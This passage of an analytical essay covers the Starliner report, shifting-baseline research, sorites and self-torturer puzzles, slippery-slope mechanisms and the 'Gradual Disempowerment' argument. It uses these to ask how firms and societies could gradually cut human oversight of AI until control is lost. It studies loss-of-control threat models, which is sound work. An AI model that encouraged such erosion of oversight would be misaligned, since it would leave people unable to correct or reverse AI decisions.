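The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) summarizes the 312-page report that NASA released that February. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier, uncrewed flights. Tests before the first flight, in 2019, had already shown that the thrusters might exceed the temperatures they were qualified for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said that investigators of the earlier flights had often stopped before finding a direct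 cause and settled for a fix or "an unexplained anomaly". NASA had closed the investigation of the gouged wing in 1992 in much the same way.

For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the program was within six months of a planned launch date. Isaacman said the repeated attempts to launch had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Michigan Public (2026). Investigators also concluded that NASA's goal of having two companies that could carry astronauts had led the program to accept greater risk.

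In announcing the report, NASA referred to qualification gaps, leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns, and did not use the phrase "normalization of deviance." But the repeated thruster trouble it described, accepted without a full explanation, resembles the history of the seals and the foam. The events in orbit fit Vaughan's theory less well, because the Starliner teams never agreed that the risk was acceptable. They argued bitterly, and some staff told investigators about yelling in meetings. Roberto (2026), a management scholar who has studied Columbia, highlights the report's finding that leaders of the program and Boeing conveyed a "posture of risk acceptance" that many others thought premature. Some people again felt they had to show that the spacecraft was unsafe.

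But the people who wanted to bring the crew home on Starliner lost the argument. After ground tests of the thrusters, NASA sent the capsule back empty in September 2024, and Wilmore and Williams returned the following March on a SpaceX spacecraft. When Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, announced the decision, he recalled that NASA had lost two shuttles and had failed to let concerns reach the top. This is some of the best evidence that NASA's knowledge of its past made a difference. On the way down, another of Starliner's thrusters failed, leaving only one to control one axis of the capsule's motion. Astronauts on board would have died if that one had failed too.

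Caution was also easier in 2024 than in 2003, because NASA had another spacecraft that could bring the crew home. The policy of having two suppliers had encouraged the agency to accept Starliner's faults, but it also gave managers a way to refuse the return flight. NASA's safety advisers argued that the agency should have declared a mishap or a close call soon after docking, which would have made it clearer who was responsible for the decision. As with the foam strike of October 2002, the label affected what people had to do next. NASA eventually classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of a cost of about $200 million and what could have happened if Starliner had failed to dock. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Isaacman said he was not comparing the flight to Challenger or Columbia.

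### What naming the process can and cannot do

These cases show that knowing about normalization of deviance is not enough to prevent it. They cannot show how often the knowledge has helped, because problems caught early seldom lead to public investigations. Evidence from other industries is little more conclusive. In a qualitative review of 33 studies of normalization of deviance in high-risk industries, Sedlar and colleagues (2023) described a similar lowering of standards during periods without bad outcomes. To find out whether teaching people the concept protects them, researchers would need to compare similar organizations that did and did not teach it.

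Air traffic control suggests that other conditions matter more than knowing about normalization of deviance. In *Dead Reckoning* (2021), Vaughan studied controllers at four American facilities and found that they routinely noticed and corrected small deviations. Controllers have to keep aircraft a set distance apart, typically five nautical miles at cruising altitude and three near an airport, unless the planes are separated by height. Letting two planes get closer than that counts as an error even if nobody was in danger. Controllers also handle many similar flights a day and see within minutes whether an instruction worked. NASA's engineers had far fewer flights to learn from, and they could revise their own limits.

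Even so, air traffic control can miss a pattern spread over many flights. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then found 85 earlier occasions, in a little over three years, when a helicopter and a plane near the same airport had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The data on these occasions existed before the collision, but nobody had acted on it in time.

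Knowing the term can help people explain why a run of successes doesn't settle an argument about safety, and it can prompt managers to ask for proof that a system is safe instead of proof that it is dangerous. It is much less useful for picking out the one dangerous fault among the many an organization has accepted, and it does not reduce what the organization loses by stopping. Vaughan turned down a request to help NASA carry out its reforms, partly because she was not trained for that work. She thought change could make another accident less likely but could never rule one out, because the pressures that had caused the first two were so hard to remove.

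## Shifting baselines: how people forget what used to be normal

Changes in NASA's standards can be traced because the agency wrote the standards down and kept files on departures from them. A standard can also shift when nobody has written it down and nothing seems to go wrong. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how this happens in his one-page essay *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, he recalls writing it quickly to fill space in a journal after another author failed to deliver.

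### Pauly's argument

Pauly wrote that fisheries scientists measure change from the fish stocks they find at the start of their careers. Each generation starts from smaller stocks than the last, so nobody measures the whole decline, even if every scientist measures correctly. Pauly thought this led scientists to underestimate the losses from overfishing and set recovery targets too low.

Suppose a stock loses 30% of its fish during each of four successive scientific careers. Each generation of scientists reports a loss of 30%, but by the end only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, of the original stock remains, a total loss of about 76%. A scientist who relied only on data from one career could not calculate that total.

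The anecdotes in Pauly's title were stories about earlier abundance. In one, a Danish colleague's grandfather complained in the 1920s about bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, where the species later almost disappeared. Pauly pointed out that astronomers routinely use ancient records of comets and sunspots, but fisheries scientists had no accepted way of using a story like this one.

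### Evidence from fishers

Researchers widely accepted the idea of shifting baselines for ten years before anyone tested it quantitatively. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005), in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California*, surveyed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations. Fish populations in the gulf had fallen steeply over the previous 60 years. The researchers asked the fishers to name once-abundant species and once-productive sites that had since declined. The oldest generation named about five times as many species and four times as many sites as the youngest. Old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as young fishers had on theirs.

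Those ratios partly reflect the length of a career. Someone who has fished for 50 years has had longer to watch species decline, and the best of several thousand days will usually beat the best of several hundred. The young fishers' beliefs about the past are harder to explain by career length. Few of them realized that large species had ever been common or that sites near the shore had been productive, although people who remembered both were still alive.

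Later studies mostly agree. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared how people of different ages or levels of experience saw the environment. Of the 77 measures of perception in those studies, 64 showed a clear direction, and in 55 of these, older people had the higher baseline or saw more change.

The review counted results without weighting them by sample size or study quality. According to the review, fisheries researchers may also not have published studies that found no difference. About 80% of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others in similar work. The most serious gap is that no study followed the same population for years to see whether its baseline fell. Every study compared people of different ages at a single time, so some of the differences could have other causes, such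 as schooling or how much time each generation spent outdoors.

### Two kinds of forgetting

*Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Papworth and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes two processes that Pauly's phrase can cover. In generational amnesia, newcomers never learn what the earlier state was like. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the change forget it and believe that things were always roughly as they are now. Personal amnesia, unlike generational amnesia, can happen in a group that nobody joins or leaves.

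They also set conditions for calling something a shifting baseline. The environment must really have changed, and any change that people perceive must agree with the biological data. If perceptions then differ with age or experience, the cause may be generational amnesia. If people instead think that present conditions also held in the past, the cause may be personal amnesia. These conditions guard against the common mistake of assuming that the oldest people remember correctly. Older people may remember a decline that never happened, an error known as memory illusion.

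Most studies in Soga and Gaston's review lacked precise data on what the places they covered used to be like, so they could not fully meet these conditions. British birds allow a better test because volunteers have counted them for decades. In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) asked the public about long-term changes in ten British species. They found evidence of shifting baselines and noted that little had been gathered before.

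The Anthropic engineer who felt that auto mode had always been there, less than a year after its release, seems to show personal amnesia. The release dates confirm that the change was real. But this was one casual remark, and he had not entirely forgotten, since he was joking about his own forgetfulness.

### How fast the unusual becomes normal

Researchers can use weather to measure how fast baselines shift, because temperature records are good and people talk about the weather constantly. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) used 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, it compared the number of tweets about weather with the temperature that week and the area's temperatures over the previous 15 years.

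People tweeted more about a cold week if such cold was unusual for the place and season. The effect faded with repetition. Once a county had been 3°C colder than its old average at that time of year for more than five years in a row, people no longer remarked on it. They stopped remarking on hot and humid weather even sooner, although the estimates were less precise. The pattern suggested that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, giving the most weight to years two to four.

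People stopped remarking on extreme weather because they had come to expect it, but it affected them as much as before. To check whether they had adapted, the researchers measured the mood of tweets that did not mention weather. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure, long after comments about the weather had returned to normal.

A baseline that follows a few years behind a steady trend makes the trend look small. If the climate warms by half a degree per decade and people compare each year with conditions four years earlier, every year seems about 0.2 degrees too warm, whether the warming has lasted ten years or eighty. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to projections with high greenhouse gas emissions, temperatures through the 21st century were only slightly above what people would expect, and 26% of years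 seemed cooler than normal. Staff who compared each year's delegation to AI with practice a few years earlier would likewise see a modest increase every time.

Their data show what people found worth mentioning, not what they could remember if asked. Twitter users are also not typical of the population, and the researchers warn that storms, fires and floods may be harder to get used to than average temperatures. Even so, the study shows that baselines can shift far faster than generations change.

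### Standards that become stricter

Standards do not always slip, because people may widen a category when examples of it become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rare, participants began to say that purplish dots they had earlier rejected were blue. Warning them did not prevent this, and neither did paying them to be consistent.

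The same thing happened with more complicated judgments. As threatening faces became rare, participants saw threats in faces they had considered harmless. Participants who played members of an ethics board rejected more borderline research proposals once clearly unethical ones were rare. On this evidence, as AI systems improve, people who review their decisions might start to object to flaws they would once have ignored.

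This is good evidence against any general law that standards become laxer. But the mechanism is compatible with Pauly's argument, because its effect depends on what is becoming rare. People count milder things as bad when bad things become rare, and they may likewise count medium-sized fish as large when large fish become rare, so a declining sea can look healthy. Levari and colleagues also ran the dot experiment in reverse. When blue dots became more common, participants applied the word "blue" more narrowly, so people who see a problem more often may call fewer cases a problem.

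Feedback can change the result. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task and, in one condition, told participants whether each answer was right. With this feedback, participants called fewer dots blue as blue became rare, while the same people called more dots blue without it. This is probably because most mistakes are false alarms when targets are rare, and people who are told about their false alarms become more reluctant to report a target.

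The greater strictness is also less reliable outside simple tasks. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study using images of skin lesions, found only a weak and statistically nonsignificant tendency of this kind when participants received no feedback. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite research that found the effect in judgments of women's body size but not men's.

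People who search for rare targets usually err in the opposite direction. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which the share of targets people missed rose from 10% to as much as 30 or 40% because targets had become rare. Someone reviewing an AI's decisions who soon hears about every false alarm could therefore miss a larger share of serious errors as they become rarer. Staff might become fussier about the wording of an AI system's letters and stop asking whether anyone should check its decisions.

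### Which past is the right baseline?

A critic could object that the idea of a shifting baseline assumes a correct baseline, and that no past state is uniquely correct. Fish stocks changed before industrial fishing began. Climate scientists use several reference periods, from preindustrial times to the last 30 years, and Moore and colleagues attribute this variety to an ambiguity inherent in any changing system.

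The objection is stronger for delegated decisions than for fisheries. An office in 2022 had no AI agents, but it already relied on spreadsheets, search engines and automated credit scores, whereas an office in 1950 had clerks with adding machines. Someone who treats 2022 as the time when people still made the decisions is taking the conditions they first knew as normal, which is the habit Pauly criticized. The earlier arrangement may also have been worse, since human officials can be slow, inconsistent and prejudiced.

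This refutes the claim that a particular year shows how much people should decide. People can still measure the change since a stated date, and a 76% decline in fish is real whether or not the original number was ideal. The past can also show what people were once able to do and how many of them it took, though no past year settles whether they have lost control of a system.

### How the two ideas differ

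Normalization of deviance requires an organization with an explicit standard, repeated departures from that standard, and officials who decide to accept them. The same few managers could make all of those decisions. A shifting baseline requires only that conditions change and that the people who knew the earlier conditions leave or forget them. Nobody has to break a rule, notice an anomaly or approve anything, and the shift can spread through an industry or a whole population.

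Normalization of deviance can lead to a shifted baseline, because new staff may take what the organization has come to accept as their starting point. By 1993 NASA staff were closing reports of foam loss as "in-family", so an engineer who joined that year would have seen foam loss as an ordinary part of spaceflight.

A shifted baseline can also be built into a written standard. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* gives the example of the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. In 2012 a British conservation committee set goals for restoring it using data from the previous ten years, although historical records showed vast changes since the early nineteenth century. The goals did not include restoring the fish communities. Managers could fully meet such a standard, with no deviance to normalize, even though the sea had already lost much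 of its life.

Turnover sometimes has the opposite effect, because newcomers can notice what insiders no longer see. That is why Vaughan suggested that NASA replace its resident sociologists every year. This works if the newcomers bring a baseline from somewhere else, which the young fishers in the Gulf of California did not have.

### A firm whose newest staff have never worked without AI

Imagine an insurer that began using AI in 2023 to draft decisions on claims. At first, employees read the whole file before refusing a claim. By 2026 they read only the AI's summary, and the newest employees have never worked any other way.

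If normalization of deviance explains the change, the firm had a rule that someone must read the file. Perhaps staff refused 200 claims after reading only the summaries during a busy month, auditors noticed, and no customer appealed successfully. Managers might then have allowed summaries for small claims and later raised the limit. An investigator would expect to find the audit reports and a series of revised rules. Old and new employees would probably largely agree that the present practice is safe, because the firm has given them all the same reasons for thinking so.

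A shifting baseline could produce the same practice without any of that paperwork. The insurer may never have had a rule about reading files, because in 2022 there was no other way to decide a claim. In this case, employees' sense of what is normal should depend on how long they have worked there. The newest employees would consider reading a whole file an unusual precaution, and a plan to check only one summary in ten would seem a small change. Employees who were there in 2022 would see the plan as the latest of several large reductions, unless they had forgotten how they used to work.

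The conditions set by Papworth and colleagues suggest how to check for shifting baselines. An investigator would first use computer logs to count the files people had opened each year, then ask employees how much checking used to be normal. If the veterans' answers matched the logs and the newcomers' answers were too low, that would point to generational amnesia. If the veterans also thought they had always worked from summaries, that would point to personal amnesia. If the veterans remembered reading more files than the logs show, past checking was less thorough than they believe.

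A hiring freeze would further separate the explanations, because it would stop generational amnesia from spreading while managers could keep approving exceptions. A survey at an insurer that had used AI since its founding in 2026 might find no disagreement, because nobody there had known anything else. Only older firms or outside records would show how much had changed.

These are predictions, and the evidence behind them comes mostly from fishing, farming and weather. AI may also be changing too fast for the comparison to hold. In the weather study, people's baseline did not yet include conditions less than two years old, which suggests that people may notice a sudden change more easily than the slow decline of a fish stock. But if firms hire many people straight from education, a new generation of users could arrive every year or two. Whether those newcomers can judge a claim without the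 system is a separate question, because it depends on their skill rather than their expectations.

### Automation bias and lock-in

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It affects individual judgments and can appear on an employee's first morning with a new system, before any standard has shifted. The insurer could test for it by planting errors in the summaries. If employees missed a contradiction within a summary they had read, automation bias would be a likely cause. If they caught those errors but missed ones that only the full file revealed, they would be working carefully, but to a standard that no longer included opening the file.

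Lock-in means that leaving an arrangement has become too expensive, whatever people think of it. An insurer that had dismissed most of its claims staff and rebuilt its software around AI might remember how it worked in 2022, believe its present checks were inadequate and still be unable to go back. Another firm might be able to restore full reading in a week but never consider it, because nobody thought anything was missing. Reminding people of the past could help the second firm, but the first would need money, trained staff and time. The danger is greater when the baseline shifts before lock-in, because people who see no great change have little reason to pay to keep the option of going back.

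## Why no single step looks like a loss of control

An organization that judges each change by a baseline that has already moved can travel a long way without ever seeing a large change. The argument that it could lose control of its AI systems like this is short:

1. People judge each step by comparing it with current practice.
2. Compared with current practice, each step looks acceptable.
3. Nobody ever has to decide whether to accept the total change.
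4. An organization can therefore lose control without anyone choosing to, and without anyone noticing a step at which it happened.

The conclusion is only that people can lose control to AI through a series of steps, none of which looks like a loss of control. Studies of fishers and of people's reactions to weather give some reason to think that people judge change by the recent past, and the history of NASA's space shuttle booster seals shows how engineers can approve a series of changes in good faith. But the argument needs careful checking because it resembles the sorites paradox and the slippery slope fallacy.

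### Twenty small cuts

Suppose an insurer's staff start by reviewing every decision its AI system makes, and each step then cuts the share they review by a tenth of its current value. After *n* steps, they review 0.9ⁿ of the decisions.

| Step | Share reviewed | Cut at this step (percentage points) | Total cut so far (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10.0 | 10 |
| 6 | 53% | 5.9 | 47 |
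| 7 | 48% | 5.3 | 52 |
| 14 | 23% | 2.5 | 77 |
| 20 | 12% | 1.4 | 88 |

Managers asked to approve a cut in review from 100% to 12% in one meeting would probably demand strong evidence that it was safe. If they make the same cut over twenty meetings, they never discuss removing more than a tenth of the remaining review at once. The cuts also get smaller in absolute terms, so the later meetings seem to matter less, although little review remains by then.

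If the managers had agreed at the start never to review less than half of the decisions, they would have had to stop at step 7, but a rule limiting each cut to a tenth would never have stopped them.

The share of decisions that people review can fall even if nobody approves a cut. If the number of AI decisions grows by 11% at each step while staff keep reviewing the same number, the share falls at the same rate as before. After 20 steps, the system makes about eight times as many decisions. Growth on that scale is realistic, since the typical Anthropic engineer's code output grew about as much in two years.

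If the system has become much more accurate, reviewing 12% of its decisions may be plenty, but nobody at the insurer has ever considered whether 12% is enough.

### Heaps and self-torturers

The sorites paradox has a similar form. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. Applying this rule repeatedly leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong, but almost nobody accepts the conclusion. Similarly, an insurer may have lost control even if nobody can name the step at which it did.

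The sorites is about when a word applies, but the philosopher Warren Quinn used a similar series to ask what a person should do. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes someone wearing a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has settings numbered from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it back down. At the top setting, after about 19 years, he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0.

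At every setting, one more turn seems harmless. Yet a wearer who always takes the money ends up worse off, by his own judgment, than if he had never started. Quinn's remedy was to choose a reasonable stopping point beforehand and keep to it. But when the wearer reaches that point, he would still prefer to go one setting further, and standard theories of rational choice give him no reason to turn down what he prefers.

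### Replies to Quinn

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy replied in 1997 that turning up the dial does add to the pain the wearer should expect. They imagined letting the wearer try the settings many times, in different orders, and describe the pain each time. Because the lowest and highest settings feel so different, the descriptions must become more severe somewhere along the dial. Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* illustrates this with a wearer who calls one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. A rational wearer would treat that as a small increase in expected pain, and would eventually find that another payment was not worth the added pain.

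If this is right, a step in delegation could do harm that nobody notices in any single case but that shows up in the records. Finding that harm might take a lot of data, since telling 3.7% from 4% by the usual statistical conventions would require roughly 65,000 observations at each setting. A large insurer might have that many small claims, but no organization has had that many disasters.

In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore point out a contradiction in Quinn's story. If setting 0 is painless and each setting feels exactly like the one before, then setting 1,000 must be painless too. They then consider a version in which some turns add a little pain, and explain why people might still keep turning. People often simplify a choice by ignoring the ways in which the options are similar and deciding on the rest. Because neighbouring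 settings are similar in pain but not in money, people who choose this way decide on the money every time. The psychologist Amos Tversky used series of options like this to get people to make contradictory choices. When he told them, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest comparing each setting with 0 instead of with its neighbour. The wearer might value a move from 0 to setting 11, which brings $110,000, at $60,000. But she might pay $50,000 to avoid a move from 0 to setting 749, even though it brings $7.49 million. She would then know not to go as far as 749, even if every turn on the way looked worthwhile.

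Managers who delegate to AI could easily make the mistake that Voorhoeve and Binmore describe. They can see the hours a step will save, but oversight looks much the same as before, so they leave it out of the comparison. The wearer can sample setting 0 before she begins, but an employee who joins the insurer at step 15 has never seen full review. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine an "amnesiac self-torturer", who has forgotten the earlier turns and has no reason to expect more. He seems rational at each turn but still ends up in agony. A firm that replaces its managers every few years could behave like him, even if no manager forgets anything.

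Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that Arntzenius and McCarthy's solution covers every case. Suppose each cigarette carried the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. The hundredth would then be no worse a choice than the first, and a smoker would never reach a point where the next cigarette stopped being worth the risk. Delegation could carry this kind of risk. If an unreviewed system had a 1% chance each month of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance over ten years would be about 70%, although no month would be more dangerous than the one before.

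Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution is that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. Someone writing a book can always read one more newspaper article and still finish, but will never finish if they do this every time. The writer has to work often enough and is free to choose when. Similarly, the self-torturer has to stop before the pain becomes unbearable, but could reasonably stop at any of many settings. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, objects that this cannot overturn standard theories of choice if such projects are merely examples of the sorites. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, though, an inquiry into how an organization lost control might not find any single decision that caused it.

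The device is simpler than delegation because its wearer knows that the series ends in agony and that the dial never turns back. People who delegate decisions to AI don't know how the series will end or when going back will become hard. They may also have good reason to change their plans. One approach White (2015) considers in *The Problem of Self-Torture* is to ask when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. Evidence that an AI system makes far fewer errors than it used to would be a reason to move a stopping point. Having reached that point without trouble would be a much weaker reason.

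### Slippery slopes that work

A slippery slope argument is a fallacy if it assumes that one step must lead to the worst outcome because no sharp line separates them. People often draw somewhat arbitrary lines, such as speed limits and voting ages, and keep to them for decades. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh therefore asks whether other people are likely to draw a line, not whether they could. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make one you oppose. Anyone who predicts a slippery slope should be able to explain how the first decision would lead to the later one.

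One step can make the next more likely by lowering its cost. If a government registers guns, confiscating them later becomes cheaper because officials know where to look. Likewise, an insurer that reorganizes its files so that an AI system can draft decisions has already paid for much of what the system would need to make them itself.

A decision can also change attitudes, because people treat the fact that something is allowed as evidence that it is right. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a person dialled. When Congress debated similar tracking of internet use in 2001, most people on both sides took that ruling for granted and argued about whether the internet was different. Many decisions about AI seem to need expert judgment and are made by institutions people trust, and Volokh expects the effect to be stronger under those conditions.

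Small changes often pass because people are too busy to examine them. They defer to whoever seems to understand the change, and anyone who objects every time risks looking petty. Journalists also lose interest, since the sixth or seventh step in a series is hardly newsworthy.

Finally, a step can change who has power over the next one. In Volokh's example, half of voters own guns. Eighty percent of owners and 25% of everyone else oppose a handgun ban, so it loses by 52.5% to 47.5%. Lawmakers then require costly safety classes, and ownership gradually falls to 40%. The ban now wins by 53% to 47%, although neither group has changed its views. The same could happen at an insurer if the people who review decisions are also the most likely to object to less review, because each cut would leave fewer of them to oppose the next.

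Volokh illustrates these mechanisms with hypothetical cases drawn from real controversies and does not measure how often they operate. He lists six routes from gun registration to confiscation and finds only two of them fairly plausible. He also notes that a first step can make a later one less likely. An AI system's early mistakes, for example, might make people less willing to hand it more decisions. His mechanisms are best used as a list of things to look for in a particular organization, not as a prediction that every organization will gradually lose control.

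### How going back becomes expensive

Managers often defend a step by saying that they can reverse it. Even when this is true of every step, they may be unable to reverse the whole series.

Suppose the insurer starts with 100 reviewers and reduces their number in line with the share of decisions they review. To undo the latest cut, it has to enlarge its current staff by about 11%, whether it has made two cuts or twenty. The latest step therefore looks easy to reverse each time. To undo all twenty cuts, the insurer has to go from 12 reviewers back to 100. If each experienced reviewer can train one newcomer a year and nobody leaves, that takes about three years, whereas undoing all the cuts made by step 7 would have taken about one. If the insurer has dismissed all its reviewers, nobody is left to train new ones.

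Competition can raise the cost further. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms that insist on strict human oversight could become uncompetitive as AI improves. Once rivals have cut staff and lowered their prices, an insurer that rehired 88 reviewers might lose its customers.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. The supply of trained people can then shrink before AI can do the work. In culture and social life, they expect avoiding AI to become a greater disadvantage as more people use it, until doing some activities without it is as hard as handling a lawsuit without a lawyer.

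### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* is also the fullest statement of the view that whole societies could lose control in this way. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has reasons to educate them and keep their support. If AI did most of the work, those reasons would weaken. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

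People might try to use one social system to correct another, but Kulveit and colleagues think this could backfire. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the profits and support everyone. Citizens would then depend on the government for their income, but the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Companies that profited from AI could meanwhile use their money to influence both politics and culture. People might eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and this loss could be "effectively irreversible". All of this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked and none sought power.

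"Gradual Disempowerment" gives several reasons why people might not notice a loss of control in time. People could grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrank, so the usual statistics would look good. Nobody has lived in a society that does not need human labour, which makes it hard to see how much protection that need provides. Researchers also lack outside reference points for judging how well a whole economy or state serves people. The paper suggests tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the complexity of new laws.

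Other researchers expect gradual change to end abruptly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk with no single agent behind it. It describes smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. The scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require such an event, so it could give even less warning.

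In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) thinks gradual scenarios leave out too much of how societies behave. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse and neglect conflict and organized opposition. People also respond to what they expect from AI, not only to what it has already done. Fear of disempowerment might therefore cause a political upheaval long before disempowerment happens, and events could take a different course or reverse.

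This criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, propose regulation and taxes, and think intervention is still possible. But they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and they never estimate how strong resistance might be. Jedlička makes opposition seem likely but doesn't show that it would succeed. Some conflict could even speed up delegation, since a government that feared a rival might hand more decisions to AI to keep up.

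*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the claim that present institutions serve people fairly well, which is also open to question. A footnote concedes that they do so imperfectly, but the paper offers no measurement. If institutions already serve many people badly, replacing some human officials with AI could be an improvement, and it would be harder to tell when things had become worse. The paper identifies plausible mechanisms, but it does not show how far they have already operated.

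### Testing the premises

People sometimes judge a step against older practice rather than current practice. In the study of weather tweets, their baseline was several years old. If the insurer cut review every three months and compared the current level with the level two years earlier, it would find a fall of 57%, which anyone who had worked there that long would find hard to overlook.

Some steps are large and public. Anthropic announced that auto mode would be the default, which gave anyone who disagreed a specific decision to oppose. But a step like this can still look acceptable, especially if test results support it.

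Steps that are each harmless alone can be harmful together if they affect one another. For example, cutting checks in one of four departments may be harmless as long as the other three still catch its mistakes, and the same may be true of each department. Evaluators who studied each cut separately could be right every time and still miss the danger of making all four. This could not happen if the harms and benefits of the steps simply added up, because a series that did more harm than good would then have to include at least one step that did more harm than good, and a careful enough evaluation would find it.

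People sometimes do decide on the total change. An insurer's board could compare the review figures from 2023 and 2026. Legislators can set limits for a whole industry, and Volokh observes that part of advocacy groups' work is to warn the public where small steps may lead. But no board or parliament has authority over the world economy, so this objection is much stronger against a claim about one firm than against *Gradual Disempowerment*.

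Institutions do sometimes reverse a decision to delegate. Australia's government, for example, abandoned Robodebt, its automated system for claiming back welfare payments. But it did so after the system had harmed people who could complain and sue. The hardest cases would be those in which a series of steps caused no visible harm until late.

A vague boundary can have clear cases on both sides. An insurer that could restore full review in a few months for a small part of its profits has not lost control. One with no trained reviewers, no files a person could read and no money to rebuild has lost it, even if nobody can say when. Volokh makes a similar point about a law against racial, sexual and religious epithets, which would clearly cover some words and clearly not others.

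He adds that the doubtful area in between can move. A judge who extends the law slightly creates a precedent, and the next judge may extend it from there. Managers could stretch their idea of a bearable burden in the same way. Recognizing a clear loss of control after it had happened would also help them little, because by definition the burden of undoing it would already be too great. They need to estimate the burden of reversing the whole series, not just the latest step, while it is still clearly bearable.

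## Algorithmic trading: from a minor tool to most of the market

US share trading went through a long series of steps like these, and the process is well documented. Over about thirty years, computers took over most of the work. Regulators publicly debated and approved many of the steps, but they never had to approve the whole change at once.

### What was left for the trader to decide

In the early 1970s, people did nearly all the work of trading stocks, including deciding what to trade, when, at what price and with whom. An investor called a broker, whose firm sent the order to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), where a specialist ran the trading in each stock. Specialists had a duty to keep trading orderly, which could mean buying with their own money when everyone else was selling.

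In 1976 the NYSE began sending small orders to its specialists electronically instead of by messenger, though the specialists still set the price. Program trading, which spread in the 1980s, went further by letting investors buy or sell a whole basket of stocks at once. Some funds used it for portfolio insurance, in which a model calculated how much to sell as the market fell. Managers had agreed to the rule beforehand, so they did not judge each sale separately. This kind of selling contributed to the 22.6% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average on October 19, 1987.

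Electronic networks then began to match buyers with sellers without a dealer. In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, adopted rules that brought these networks' prices into the public quotes. In 2001 exchanges finished switching from fractions of a dollar to cents. The smallest possible difference between two prices, once 12.5 cents, was now one cent, so dealers earned less on each trade. Large investors increasingly used algorithms to split their orders into small pieces. The trader chose how much to sell and which algorithm to use, and the algorithm set the time, size and destination of each piece.

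Until then, a rule had protected the best displayed price even if it came from a person on a trading floor, so faster markets sometimes had to wait for slower ones. Regulation NMS, adopted in 2005, ended that protection for manual quotes. Trading in NYSE-listed stocks was still mainly manual until October 2006, when the exchange began to offer fully automated access to its quotes. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) shows how much changed in less than five years:

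| Trading in NYSE-listed stocks | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of volume traded on the NYSE itself | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| Average time for the NYSE to fill a small order | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| Trades per day at all venues | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

The first row shows where people traded, not how much of the trading computers did. The share of trading volume from high-frequency firms is a better guide to that. These firms trade with their own money and send and cancel orders within fractions of a second. People at the firms write the strategies and set the limits but do not decide on individual trades. In early 2010 the SEC reported that estimates of the firms' share were typically 50% of volume or higher. Estimates since then have mostly stayed around half, though they depend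 on what counts as high-frequency trading. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) notes that the term had no precise legal definition.

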